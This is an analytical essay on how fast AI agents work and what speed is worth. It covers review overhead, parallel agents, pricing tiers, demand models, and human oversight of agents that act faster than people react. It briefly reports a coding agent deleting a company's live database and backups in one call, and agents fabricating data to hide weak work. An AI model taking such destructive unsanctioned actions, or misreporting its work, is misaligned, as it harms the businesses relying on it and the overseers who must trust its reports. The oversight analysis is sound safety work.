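But a quicker start does little for a test suite that runs for ten minutes, and calls longer than a minute take up most of the time spent on tools. To shorten them, programmers would have to split the work across more processors or have the agent run less of it. Experiments are even harder to speed up. The available chips limit how fast a model can be trained to test an idea, so a faster agent can only choose its experiments better or plan the next one while it waits. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the same conference that he could see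 relatively big models running at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second. At that speed, agents would spend nearly all their time waiting for something other than the model.

### The same work done by people and by agents

Agents finish many office tasks much faster than people do. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the two on data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents were 88.3% faster and cost at least 90% less. If "88.3% faster" means they took 88.3% less time, they were about 8.5 times as fast. Their work was worse, and they often made up data to hide its shortcomings.

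The time an agent saves also depends on how long people spend checking and correcting its work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, took this time into account for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other experts compared the models' results with human ones without being told which was which. The professionals estimated that a task took 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's draft took 109 minutes.

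In the one-try case, an expert reviews one draft and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't better than a human's. If the model takes M minutes, review R and the human task H, and a share w of drafts are good enough, the average time is

M + R + (1 − w)H.

With repeated tries, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, which takes (M + R)/w minutes on average.

| Model | Drafts better than the expert's | Speed relative to expert, without review | One try | Repeated tries |
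|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

The fastest model, GPT-4o, made the experts slower overall because they had to redo so much of its work. GPT-5, the slowest, saved the most time. Making it infinitely fast would have raised its one-try speedup only from 1.12 to 1.14, because the model took just 4.5 of the 360 minutes.

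These figures probably understate the savings. They count a draft as a failure even if it equals the human's work, and assume that the expert then starts again from scratch. When OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing drafts, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore treats 1.12 as a lower limit. The upper limit is 3.56, which applies if no draft needs correction and review still takes 109 minutes. Today's models are better than GPT-5, so the true figure has presumably moved towards the upper limit. If 80% of drafts were good enough, for example, the one-try figure would be about 2.1.

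In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed 16 experienced developers on 246 issues in open-source projects, deciding at random whether they could use AI on each issue. They took 19% longer on issues where they could use AI. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that total hours rose by 24%, and that with so few developers a small speedup can't quite be ruled out. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but there were only nine of them and METR warns that the sample may not be representative. METR's better-known "time horizons" measure how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent runs.

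People can save time by checking less, but then more errors get through. Lijo cites an experiment that gave management consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants given GPT-4 and some training took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worth it only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

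Better models should shorten review, though perhaps slowly. In Lijo's mathematical model, a reviewer weighs the time spent checking against the harm from missing an error. Each tenfold cut in the error rate saves the same number of minutes, whether from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%, until errors are so rare that checking isn't worthwhile. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, each tenfold cut saves about 11.5 minutes.

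Another model can review the work, but that takes time too. In one of Lijo's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short financial briefs and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked every figure. This took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and the review found nothing to correct.

### When many agents can replace one fast agent

When a job splits into independent parts, ten standard agents can finish it as quickly as one agent that is ten times as fast. They also save time by running their tools in parallel. For example, they can run ten slow test suites at once if there are enough processors.

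Running many agents also helps when a job needs only one successful attempt and success is easy to recognise. If each agent's attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 agents and 99% with 460. Without a reliable check, someone would have to go through hundreds of wrong answers to find the right one.

According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Their combined running time was up to 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. Mathematics suits this kind of parallel work because agents can pursue different ideas separately, and a computer can check a formal proof without human review.

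Sequential thinking probably contributed much less than the number of agents did. At 50 tokens per second, a chain of reasoning could have reached at most about 16 million tokens in 88 hours, even if it passed from agent to agent. A person thinking at 8.4 tokens per second, the rate Steinhardt assumed in his 2023 forecast, would need about 13 forty-hour weeks to produce that many. Matching the longest chain possible at Ultrafast speed would take that person about two years of forty-hour weeks. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours don't include some of the thinking behind the result.

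Extra agents help much less when each step depends on the result of the one before. A programmer looking for a bug changes something, runs the program and reads the error before deciding what to try next. Current agents mostly work this way. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues studied made only 1.2 tool calls per step on average. At KAIST, agents of one design planned several tool calls in advance so they could run while the model was still writing, but the two overlapped for only 18% of the total time.

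Agents that work together also have to keep track of each other. At 50 tokens per second each, 10,000 agents write half a million tokens a second, enough to fill a million-token context in two seconds. Each agent can therefore follow only a tiny part of what the others are doing, and has to rely on summaries or on results that a computer has checked.

### The speeds in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, assumes that agents will be fast and numerous. In March 2027, its fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a coding agent, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. By September it has 300,000 copies of a better model that thinks at about 50 times human speed, so each copy does about a year of human thinking every week.

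The scenario's thinking speeds look realistic. At Steinhardt's figure of 8.4 tokens per second for a human, 30 times human speed is about 250 tokens per second and 50 times is 420. OpenAI's Ultrafast service can already reach speeds in that range. This compares only the rate of writing, and the scenario also assumes that its models are at least as good as the best humans.

Running 300,000 agents at that speed would be harder. If all of them wrote at once, they would produce 126 million tokens per second. Based on the break-even estimate for GPT-6 Astra, an ultrafast token might need up to 12 times as much chip time as a standard one. The agents could therefore need as much hardware as 1.5 billion standard tokens per second. By Epoch AI's estimate of what 3.4 million Nvidia chips could produce, OpenBrain would need about 8% of those chips if requests were short, 25% if each request had 25,000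 tokens of input, and three times the full 3.4 million if each had 128,000. The last figure is too high for agents, which reuse their caches and often wait for tools. But the plan would still take a large share of the world's chips as of the end of 2025, and those chips could not be used for experiments.

The claim that a year passes every week is true of the agents' thinking but not of their experiments. A researcher who spends half the time thinking and half waiting for results would work less than twice as fast if they could think 50 times as fast. The machine-learning agent that Chang and colleagues tested spent 90% of its time on experiments, so the same increase in thinking speed would make it about 11% faster overall.

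The scenario accounts for much of this. OpenBrain lacks the chips to run enough experiments, so 200,000 coding agents make its research only four times as fast, and 300,000 better ones make it about 50 times as fast. But faster thinking alone could not make work that depends on experiments anywhere near 50 times as fast. Most of that speedup would have to come from agents choosing much better experiments, learning more from each one, or finding ways to do without them.

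## The speed that costs least once waiting is counted

A faster tier saves less time than its token speed suggests, so whether it is worth buying depends on what that time is worth. Let V be the value of time, meaning what one hour of waiting for the result costs the buyer. If a million output tokens cost P dollars and the model writes s tokens per second, the buyer's total cost per million tokens is

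P + V × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × s).

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, at about 37.5 tokens per second at standard speed, 75 in fast mode and 300 in Ultrafast. At these speeds, a million tokens take 7.4 hours, 3.7 hours and 56 minutes, respectively. A million output tokens cost $50, $100 and $300 on the API, the service through which developers connect their own software to the model, so this example combines speeds from one product with prices from another.

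| Cost of an hour's wait | Standard | Fast | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $100 | $300 |
| $10 | $124 | $137 | $309 |
| $30 | $272 | $211 | $328 |
| $100 | $791 | $470 | $393 |
| $300 | $2,272 | $1,211 | $578 |

Fast mode costs $50 more than standard and saves 3.7 hours, so it is the better buy if an hour of waiting costs more than $13.50. Ultrafast costs another $200 and saves a further 2.8 hours, so it is worth buying if an hour of waiting costs more than $72. Most professionals in rich countries earn more than $13.50 an hour, so fast mode is usually worth paying for if they do nothing else while waiting for Astra.

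The thresholds are probably somewhat higher for API customers, because the API may be faster than Codex. WorkOS, a software company, ran the same work through both at standard speed, only four times each, and measured 39.2 output tokens per second on the API and 28.1 in Codex. If the API were 1.4 times as fast as Codex in every tier, each upgrade would save fewer hours, and the thresholds would be about $19 and $101.

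The next table gives thresholds for other models, assuming a standard speed of 50 tokens per second and the full advertised speedup. It compares each tier with the next slower one.

| Tier | Extra price per million tokens | Hours saved | Worth buying above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast, February 2026 | $125 | 3.3 | $37.50 an hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 fast | $20 | 3.3 | $6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 fast | $40 | 3.3 | $12 |
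| GPT-6.2 Astra fast | $40 | 3.3 | $12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $40 | 1.5 | $26 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, from March | $160 | 1.5 | $105 |

The last two rows assume that Ultrafast runs GPT-6.2 Astra at eight times the standard speed, as it does GPT-6 Astra.

### How tool calls raise the thresholds

A long tool call does not change these thresholds by itself, because a ten-minute test run adds the same ten minutes on every tier. The number of tool calls matters much more, because the agent resends its whole history as input after each one, and input also costs more on the faster tiers.

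The median AgentX request has 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for Astra's cached input at standard speed. Vercel lists $2 for fast mode, and Ultrafast should cost $6 if its input price rises in the same proportion as its output price. The table assumes all input is cached.

| | Standard | Fast | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8.8 cents | 17.6 cents | 52.8 cents |
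| Output | 2.1 cents | 4.1 cents | 12.4 cents |
| Time to write the output | 11 s | 5.5 s | 1.4 s |

Fast mode now costs 10.9 cents more and saves 5.5 seconds, so it is worth it only if waiting costs more than $71 an hour. Ultrafast is worth choosing over fast mode only above about $380 an hour. Both thresholds are more than five times as high as before, because most of the surcharge is for input. With 8,000 tokens of history instead of 88,000, the threshold for fast mode would be about $19 an hour.

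So agents that make hundreds of short steps on a large project get the worst value from speed, even though they would seem to need it most. Developers can improve that value by keeping the history short or having the agent do more in each step.

### Erdil's measure of demand for speed

Erdil describes the buyer differently. In his 2025 paper, the value of a token depends on how fast it arrives, in proportion to speed to the power α. The buyer picks the speed that gives the most value for money, which means maximising

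(tokens per second)^α / (price per million tokens).

A token generated twice as fast is worth twice as much if α is 1, and eight times as much if α is 3.

Raising the speed by 1% raises the value of each token by about α%. It also raises the price by a percentage equal to the elasticity. As long as the elasticity is below α, the buyer gains by going faster. On most hardware the elasticity climbs with speed, so the best speed is where the two are equal. In logarithms, the buyer maximises α ln s − ln P, and setting the derivative with respect to ln s to zero gives

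d ln P / d ln s = α.

Erdil estimated α from market data, without surveying buyers. He assumed that competition pushes every provider to the speed customers like best, and found that an α of about 3 made his cost curves match the speeds and prices Artificial Analysis recorded in 2024.

This is a rough figure. Two table captions in the paper give α as 4 and a third gives it as 3, and the results are not quite consistent. For Llama 3 70B with 16-bit parameters, the best option is 69 tokens per second at $0.52 per million in one table and 83 at $0.70 in another. The second is 20% faster for 35% more, so a buyer with an α of 3 should prefer it, yet the table with an α of 3 lists the slower option. The tables probably come from different versions of the paper's model.

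The exact value of α matters little near a chip's top speed, where costs rise steeply. In Erdil's simple formula for the same Llama model, the elasticity is about 1 at 192 tokens per second, 3 at 224 and 4 at 228. A buyer with an α of 3 would therefore choose almost the same speed as one with an α of 4. For the same reason, we can infer little about buyers' impatience from the speeds on sale.

### What an α of 3 means in dollars per hour

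The value-of-time model leads to a similar rule. Going 1% faster saves about 1% of the waiting cost and adds the elasticity, in percent, to the token cost. The cheapest speed is therefore where

elasticity = waiting cost / token cost.

A buyer with an α of 3 behaves as if waiting costs three times as much as the tokens. In Erdil's data this works out to a low hourly cost, because the tokens were cheap. Fireworks sold Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million tokens. Three times 90 cents is $2.70, and a million tokens took 1.85 hours, so waiting cost about $1.46 an hour. For the smaller Llama 3 8B, at 400 tokens per second and 20 cents per million, waiting cost 86 cents an hour.

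Nobody's working time is that cheap, so either nobody was waiting for most of those tokens or the hardware could not run much faster at a reasonable price. Both explanations are plausible. Erdil notes that providers already ran these models within a factor of two of their top speed.

The same buyer would behave very differently with a more expensive model. At $50 per million tokens and 37.5 tokens per second, a buyer who values time at $1.46 an hour incurs only $11 of waiting cost per million tokens, about a fifth of the token price. Waiting would cost three times as much as the tokens only if the buyer valued time at $20 an hour. An α estimated from cheap models is therefore of little use for predicting how buyers of expensive models behave, since people do not become more patient when a model's price goes up.

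### Whether 2026 prices fit

An α of 3 gives an absurd result when applied to Astra's token speeds. If standard service scores 1, fast mode scores 2³/2 = 4 and Ultrafast scores 8³/6 = 85, so every customer should buy Ultrafast, yet OpenAI sells all three. Standard service scores highest only if α is below 0.86, and fast mode doesn't score highest at any α.

The speed of standard service doesn't fit an α of 3 either. On the GB300 rack, the cost elasticity reaches 3 at very roughly 145 tokens per second for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 215 for GLM 5.3. If most buyers had an α of 3, providers of leading models would have good reason to make their standard speed close to these. They offer around 50 tokens per second, though a chip shortage may partly explain this.

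But buyers want finished tasks, and the fit improves a lot if speed means the speed of the whole task. For everyday coding requests, the model accounts for about 41% of the elapsed time. By Amdahl's law, doubling token speed therefore makes a request only 1.26 times as fast, and increasing it eightfold makes the request 1.56 times as fast.

| Tier | Speed of the whole request | Price | Score at α = 3 |
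|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fast | 1.26 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Ultrafast | 1.56 | 6 | 0.63 |

A coder with an α of 3 would be almost indifferent between standard and fast mode, and would turn down Ultrafast. Time spent in tools raises the α needed to justify fast mode from 1 to 3. The close match with Erdil's figure is a coincidence, since his data covered text generation without tools. Still, a moderately impatient buyer could well choose any of the slower tiers at 2026 prices.

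Some customers accepted worse terms than these, and any who did the sums first put a high value on time. The spring offer for GPT-5.5 in Codex had an elasticity of 2.3, so it was worth taking only if α was at least 2.3, even for a task that consisted only of writing tokens. OpenAI's *Speed* lists the same speedup for GPT-5.4 at twice the standard credits, which required an α of at least 1.7.

### Who has a high value of time

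OpenAI's own engineers use Ultrafast during outages to read logs, trace errors and prepare fixes, according to the company's August account of the service's early users. Suppose an outage costs a business $10,000 an hour and the diagnosis takes 50,000 tokens of reasoning in sequence. Astra would generate those tokens in 22 minutes at standard speed and in under 3 minutes on Ultrafast. Ultrafast would raise the cost of the output from $2.50 to $15, but the 19 minutes saved would be worth more than $3,000.

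Customer support and online shopping are different because the person waiting does not work for the company paying for the agent. A shopper's time costs the shop nothing, but a shopper who gets bored may leave without buying. The value of waiting time then depends on how soon people give up. It could be very high in the first few seconds and zero once the customer has gone.

In finance, OpenAI suggests analysing market signals and suspicious transactions while conditions are still changing. The one customer it quotes from that industry, John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, talks instead about developers working in a more focused way alongside a fast model. Even at 750 tokens per second, a 100-token answer takes 0.13 seconds, far too slow for trades that computers decide in microseconds, but Ultrafast could help a trader react to a news report.

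Research teams at OpenAI often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in one working day. A fixed value per hour is misleading here, because cutting an overnight job from eight hours to four gains nothing if everyone is asleep, while cutting it to one hour lets the team try again before lunch. For a company racing its rivals to build better models, an extra round a day could be worth far more than its researchers' wages. The gain is limited to work that doesn't have to wait for the experiments to run.

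All of this comes from the company selling the service, which gave no figures for how much time or money early users saved.

Some customers also pay for reliability. OpenAI called fast mode "priority processing" until July 30, 2026, and still advertises its consistent speed at peak demand. Someone running a voice assistant may care more about the slowest 1% of replies than about the average.

A person who wants to follow the text as it appears doesn't need the top speed tiers. The developer Martin Alderson finds that a skim-reader can keep up with at most about 100 tokens per second, and that anything below 50 feels increasingly slow. But Alderson adds that models now spend most of their time on reasoning that the user never sees. At 100 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning would take more than three minutes, so higher speeds would still help.

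### Who has almost none

Many jobs have no one waiting for them. A company that sorts a million old documents, or tests a new product on thousands of sample questions, may not look at the results until the next day. Running several agents at once also lowers the cost of waiting. By the simple thresholds above, an engineer whose time costs $80 an hour should buy Ultrafast when watching a single agent. If the engineer instead keeps ten agents busy and reviews one while the others work, a delay in any one of them costs perhaps $8 an hour or less, and standard service is cheapest.

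Delayed service suits bulk work but is nearly useless for individual questions, because the total saving grows with the size of the job while the maximum delay stays the same. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens immediately and $28 if the buyer can wait up to two hours. On a single answer of 10,000 tokens, the discount saves 12 cents, so a full two-hour wait pays off only if an hour is worth less than 6 cents. On a job of 100 million tokens made up of independent requests, it saves $1,200, or $600 for each hour of a full two-hour wait.

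### How much of each speed people buy

The best evidence would be the share of tokens that providers sell in each tier, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to publish it. Indirect signs suggest strong demand for both the fastest and slowest tiers.

Demand for the fastest service seems to exceed supply. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* asks applicants for the GPT-5.6 Sol version to describe their workload and "latency pain", and says that OpenAI will choose customers by how well their work fits and by available capacity. Under this selection, the number of buyers reflects OpenAI's supply of chips and is a poor measure of how many people would pay.

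The limits on Astra's batch service suggest that some customers have a lot of work that can wait. OpenAI lets its largest customers queue 15 billion tokens for batch processing, which would take more than six hours to send at their maximum rate for immediate requests. Customers on the lowest paid level can queue only three minutes' worth. Actual use could be much lower than these limits.

Some buyers may also be getting speed from better models instead of faster tiers. In OpenAI's simulations of computer work, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Doubling the speed of everything the older model did, including its tool use, would have saved only slightly more time. CloudZero reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers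 should look at the price of a completed task. That argument suits a company launching an expensive model, but it is sound, because at the same price and speed per token, a model that needs half as many tokens halves both the bill and the wait.

### Barnett's prediction about speed and quality

Before any of these tiers existed, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, debated online whether buyers would want AI systems that think much faster than people. The other side predicted that for many applications buyers would "considerably prefer" faster models, including ones much faster than humans, and would often put speed ahead of quality. They expected the same for work such as running a company, where AI systems would reach fairly good judgments very quickly, gain less and less from further thought, and so make decisions much sooner. They also argued that an economy doubling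 in size every few weeks would have to design and build things faster than any human could.

Barnett expected buyers to care more about quality than speed. People preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 for much of their work even though it was slower, and he thought they would keep choosing quality as models took on harder problems. For the most important and complex decisions, he guessed that AI would settle within 10 to 100 times human speed, and that for some tasks it might be slower than a person. He also doubted that thinking speed matters as much as the number of good decisions made in a year, which adding more minds can increase just as well.

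Current speeds are consistent with both predictions. At Steinhardt's figure of 8.4 tokens per second for human thought, Astra's standard speed of 37.5 is 4.5 times human speed, Ultrafast's 300 is 36 times, and the 750 that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol is 89 times. All three are within Barnett's range. But some buyers want much more speed than the standard tier offers, as the other side expected. Barnett had asked for a prediction that could be checked soon, such as whether tokens per second would start to rise substantially. They have risen substantially for premium service but not for the standard service of leading models.

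The trade-off between speed and quality still exists. Epoch AI found that among the best combinations of accuracy and running time, halving the error rate typically makes a model take two to six times as long. Alderson has noticed that users soon lose the time they gain from a quick model when its work is broken and has to be redone.

But service tiers sell the same model at different speeds, so a buyer can get a faster answer without accepting a worse model, or use the extra speed to get a better answer. If Epoch AI's range also held for a single model that reasons for longer, an eightfold speedup would allow enough extra reasoning in the same time to halve the error rate once at the pessimistic end and three times at the optimistic end. That answer would use eight times as many tokens, each at six times the standard price. Someone who needs an excellent answer by a deadline might pay that,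 but someone with no deadline could get the same answer at standard speed for a sixth of the cost.

### Why several speeds survive, and what could change the mix

The cheapest speed depends on the job, because an hour saved can be worth nothing for an overnight job and thousands of dollars during an outage. The same company can have both on the same day. Most buyers have no reason to pay for the fastest speed that physics allows, though Gwern is right that the speed of human thought is not a natural limit for AI. At today's prices, and with the long histories agents process, a typical coding agent belongs on the standard tier unless someone whose time is expensive is waiting for it.

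Cheaper tokens would push buyers towards speed. If every tier became ten times cheaper, the simple thresholds for Astra would fall from $13.50 and $72 an hour to $1.35 and $7.20, and almost anyone waiting for an answer would choose Ultrafast. Cheaper fast hardware would have the same effect by shrinking only the premium for speed. During the half-price offer on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, the threshold for Ultrafast is $26 an hour, compared with $105 afterwards. However, buyers may respond to lower prices by moving to a larger model, which would raise the cost of speed again.

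Limited power, by contrast, favours slower service. A site that can't get more electricity has to give up many slow tokens for each fast one, so the price of the fast token has to cover what the slow ones would have earned. Longer unattended jobs would also favour slow service, because an agent that works through the night only has to finish by morning. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, developers already left their agents idle more than nine-tenths of the time.

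Competition could overturn these calculations, because in a race the value of an hour depends on what rivals do. Suppose two firms each need a million tokens of sequential reasoning to reach a result worth $1,000 to whoever gets it first. If both use standard service, each pays $50 and has an even chance of winning, for an average gain of $450. If only one switches to Ultrafast, it pays $300, wins for certain and gains $700. If both switch, the odds are even again and each gains only $200 on average, but neither would benefit from switching back alone, because it would lose the race and the $50 it spent.

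Any prize above $500 creates this trap at Astra's prices. The result arrives six and a half hours sooner, which may benefit the rest of the world, but the firms pay more for the same chance of winning. Such races are the most likely reason for agents to run much faster than their users would otherwise choose, and they also discourage anyone from slowing an agent down to check its work.

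## Human oversight when an agent acts faster than people react

A person supervising an agent as it works needs time to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent, which keeps working in the meantime. The reaction gap is what the agent does between the first visible sign of trouble and the person's response.

Suppose the supervisor takes ten seconds to respond. At 37.5 tokens per second, GPT-6 Astra's standard speed in Codex, the agent writes 375 tokens in that time. At Ultrafast's 300 tokens per second, it writes 3,000. The supervisor can read only about 40 words in those ten seconds, so even at standard speed the agent writes far more than the supervisor can read.

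Tokens do no harm until the agent acts on them, usually through a tool call. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median step had 184 tokens and the average step had 1.2 tool calls, or very roughly 150 tokens per call. At that ratio, an agent that wrote without a break would make 2.4 calls in ten seconds at standard speed and 20 on Ultrafast.

Real agents write in bursts. They wait about 3.1 seconds for the first token of each step, and then they wait for their tools.

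| In ten seconds | 37.5 tokens per second | 300 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, writing without a break | 375 | 3,000 |
| Tool calls, writing without a break | 2.4 | 20 |
| Tool calls, with a 3.1-second wait before each step | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Tool calls, if tools also take 10 seconds per step | 0.7 | 0.9 |

When tools are slow, a faster tier makes almost no difference. The average call took 16.8 seconds, but in the Claude sessions 70% finished in under a second. A faster tier makes the most difference during runs of short calls, such as file edits, but even then it only about doubles the number of actions unless the provider also shortens the wait for the first token.

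Agents that reason less act more often per token. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* reports that tool calls made up 88 to 98% of the output from a version of Google's Gemma without reasoning, while thinking made up 46 to 68% of the output from the reasoning version. If supervisors can see an agent's written reasoning and have time to read it, it can also warn them before the agent acts.

A single call can do serious damage, so the number of calls is a poor measure of harm. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, along with its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did this in one call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, and caused a 30-hour outage. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports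 that the data was eventually recovered, and warns that part of the account comes from the chatbot itself. A supervisor who took ten seconds to respond would have been too late, and running the agent on a slower tier would hardly have helped.

### How long drivers need to take back control

Some of the best measurements of how fast people step in come from research on automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to steer, brake or press a button after an alert or a hazard. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no need to hurry.

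Drivers responded in an average of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations, such as a collision at most eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers responded 1.4 seconds sooner to an alert they could hear or feel than to one they could only see, though few studies tested this.

Drivers of real cars may be quicker. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported. Those were probably test drivers already watching the road. Some drivers also respond much more slowly than the average, so a car that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little time.

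All these times end at the driver's first deliberate movement, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees, but responding well takes longer. According to one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, while ten seconds is adequate according to another. Drivers with too little time respond sooner but worse, and they tend to overreact.

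Like a distracted driver, a supervisor busy with other work has to notice the alert, stop what they are doing and make sense of a situation they haven't been following. The supervisor's job is harder because a driver can see a stopped car at a glance, while an agent's mistake may be in a long command or in a file it changed ten steps earlier. Ten seconds is therefore an optimistic estimate of how long a supervisor needs to judge whether the agent is wrong.

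But a driver has to take control of a moving car, while a supervisor often only has to press a button. Pausing an agent for a few minutes usually does no harm. Supervisors who can stop the agent first and investigate afterwards should get much closer to drivers' reaction times.

### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

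The contract fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, and by 2:45:28 buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening in a market. Kirilenko and colleagues think pauses this short help by stopping traders from racing to get their orders in first. In their analysis, high-frequency trading programs made the crash worse by racing in this way, but did not cause it. They recommend more short pauses, each followed by an orderly reopening.

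One recovery is weak evidence that the pause worked. The pause covered only the futures contract, and many individual shares kept falling after it. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

The closest parallel is with agents that react to each other, such as buying and selling agents from different companies. The program that sold the futures did what its owner had set it to do, and the trouble arose when its trades combined with everyone else's. A person supervising any one of the trading programs might have seen nothing wrong.

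Agents are harder to stop all at once than trading programs. The exchange could halt every trader in the contract together, but agents work through thousands of separate websites and services that have no common switch. Agents are also much slower, with seconds rather than milliseconds between actions.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the software failed on August 1, 2012. A technician had forgotten to copy new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server no longer tracked when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. It made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

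That is about 1,500 trades and $170,000 a second, so a ten-second delay would have cost about $1.7 million. People took much longer than that to find the cause, and most of the loss came during that time. Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits on each account, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had acted on them.

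Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code on those servers too.

An automatic limit would have been far quicker than any of these people. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion in total, or $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, an enforced limit would have stopped the trading within the first second.

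A company running agents could easily repeat the human failures at Knight, where staff didn't read warnings, couldn't see clearly what the system was doing and rushed a fix. Reacting faster wouldn't have helped much, because staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight's technical failure is less typical of agents. Its software repeated one mistake millions of times, which a simple count would have caught, while an agent's mistakes vary and some happen only once. Agents also make at most a few calls a second, although any call can start a program that runs as fast as Knight's. Unlike Knight's software, an agent sometimes detects its own mistake and stops.

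### What each remedy costs in speed

The harm an agent does before anyone responds is roughly

harmful actions per second × seconds until the response × harm per action.

Rate limits reduce the first factor. If an agent can delete at most six files a minute, it deletes about one in the ten seconds a person takes to respond. A limit on every tool call would waste the buyer's money, because at six calls a minute a 120-call task takes 20 minutes however fast the model writes. A limit on only deletions, payments and outgoing messages barely slows the agent, which can still read and reason at full speed. No rate limit would have protected PocketOS, because a single call did the damage.

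Markets have also tried rate limits, which cap how many messages a trader may send to an exchange. Kirilenko and colleagues prefer pauses, because they expect fast traders to pass the cost of such limits on to everyone else.

Automatic halts shorten the response time by stopping the agent when it spends more than a set amount, deletes too many files or keeps running into errors. An agent should usually stay stopped until someone has looked at its work, whereas a market can reopen after five seconds because other traders are ready to step in.

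A halt doesn't slow an agent until it happens, so its main drawback is the delay from false alarms. If one task in ten stops needlessly and a person takes five minutes to restart it, the average task takes 30 seconds longer. Halts also catch only what their designers thought to measure, and stopping at the wrong moment, such as halfway through moving a database, can itself do damage.

Making changes reversible reduces the harm per action. An agent can work on a copy at full speed, and a person can review the result once before it goes live. Backups that the agent can't reach add no waiting time. Staged changes reach a small group of users first, then everyone. They can be slow, because a day-long trial takes more time than the agent saved by writing faster.

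For a staged rollout to catch faults, the new code also has to be in real use during the early stages, and someone has to check the results. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the trading it was written for didn't begin until August 1, so the early stages probably couldn't have revealed the fault. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident.

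### How approvals eat into a faster tier

Having a person approve an action before it happens is the surest remedy, but the agent then has to wait for approval. One example is a task of 100 median steps, with 18,400 tokens, a 3.1-second wait before each step and 120 one-second tool calls.

| Approvals | Standard | Ultrafast | Ultrafast is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 minutes | 8.2 minutes | 1.9 times |
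| One, which takes 10 seconds | 15.5 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 1.9 times |
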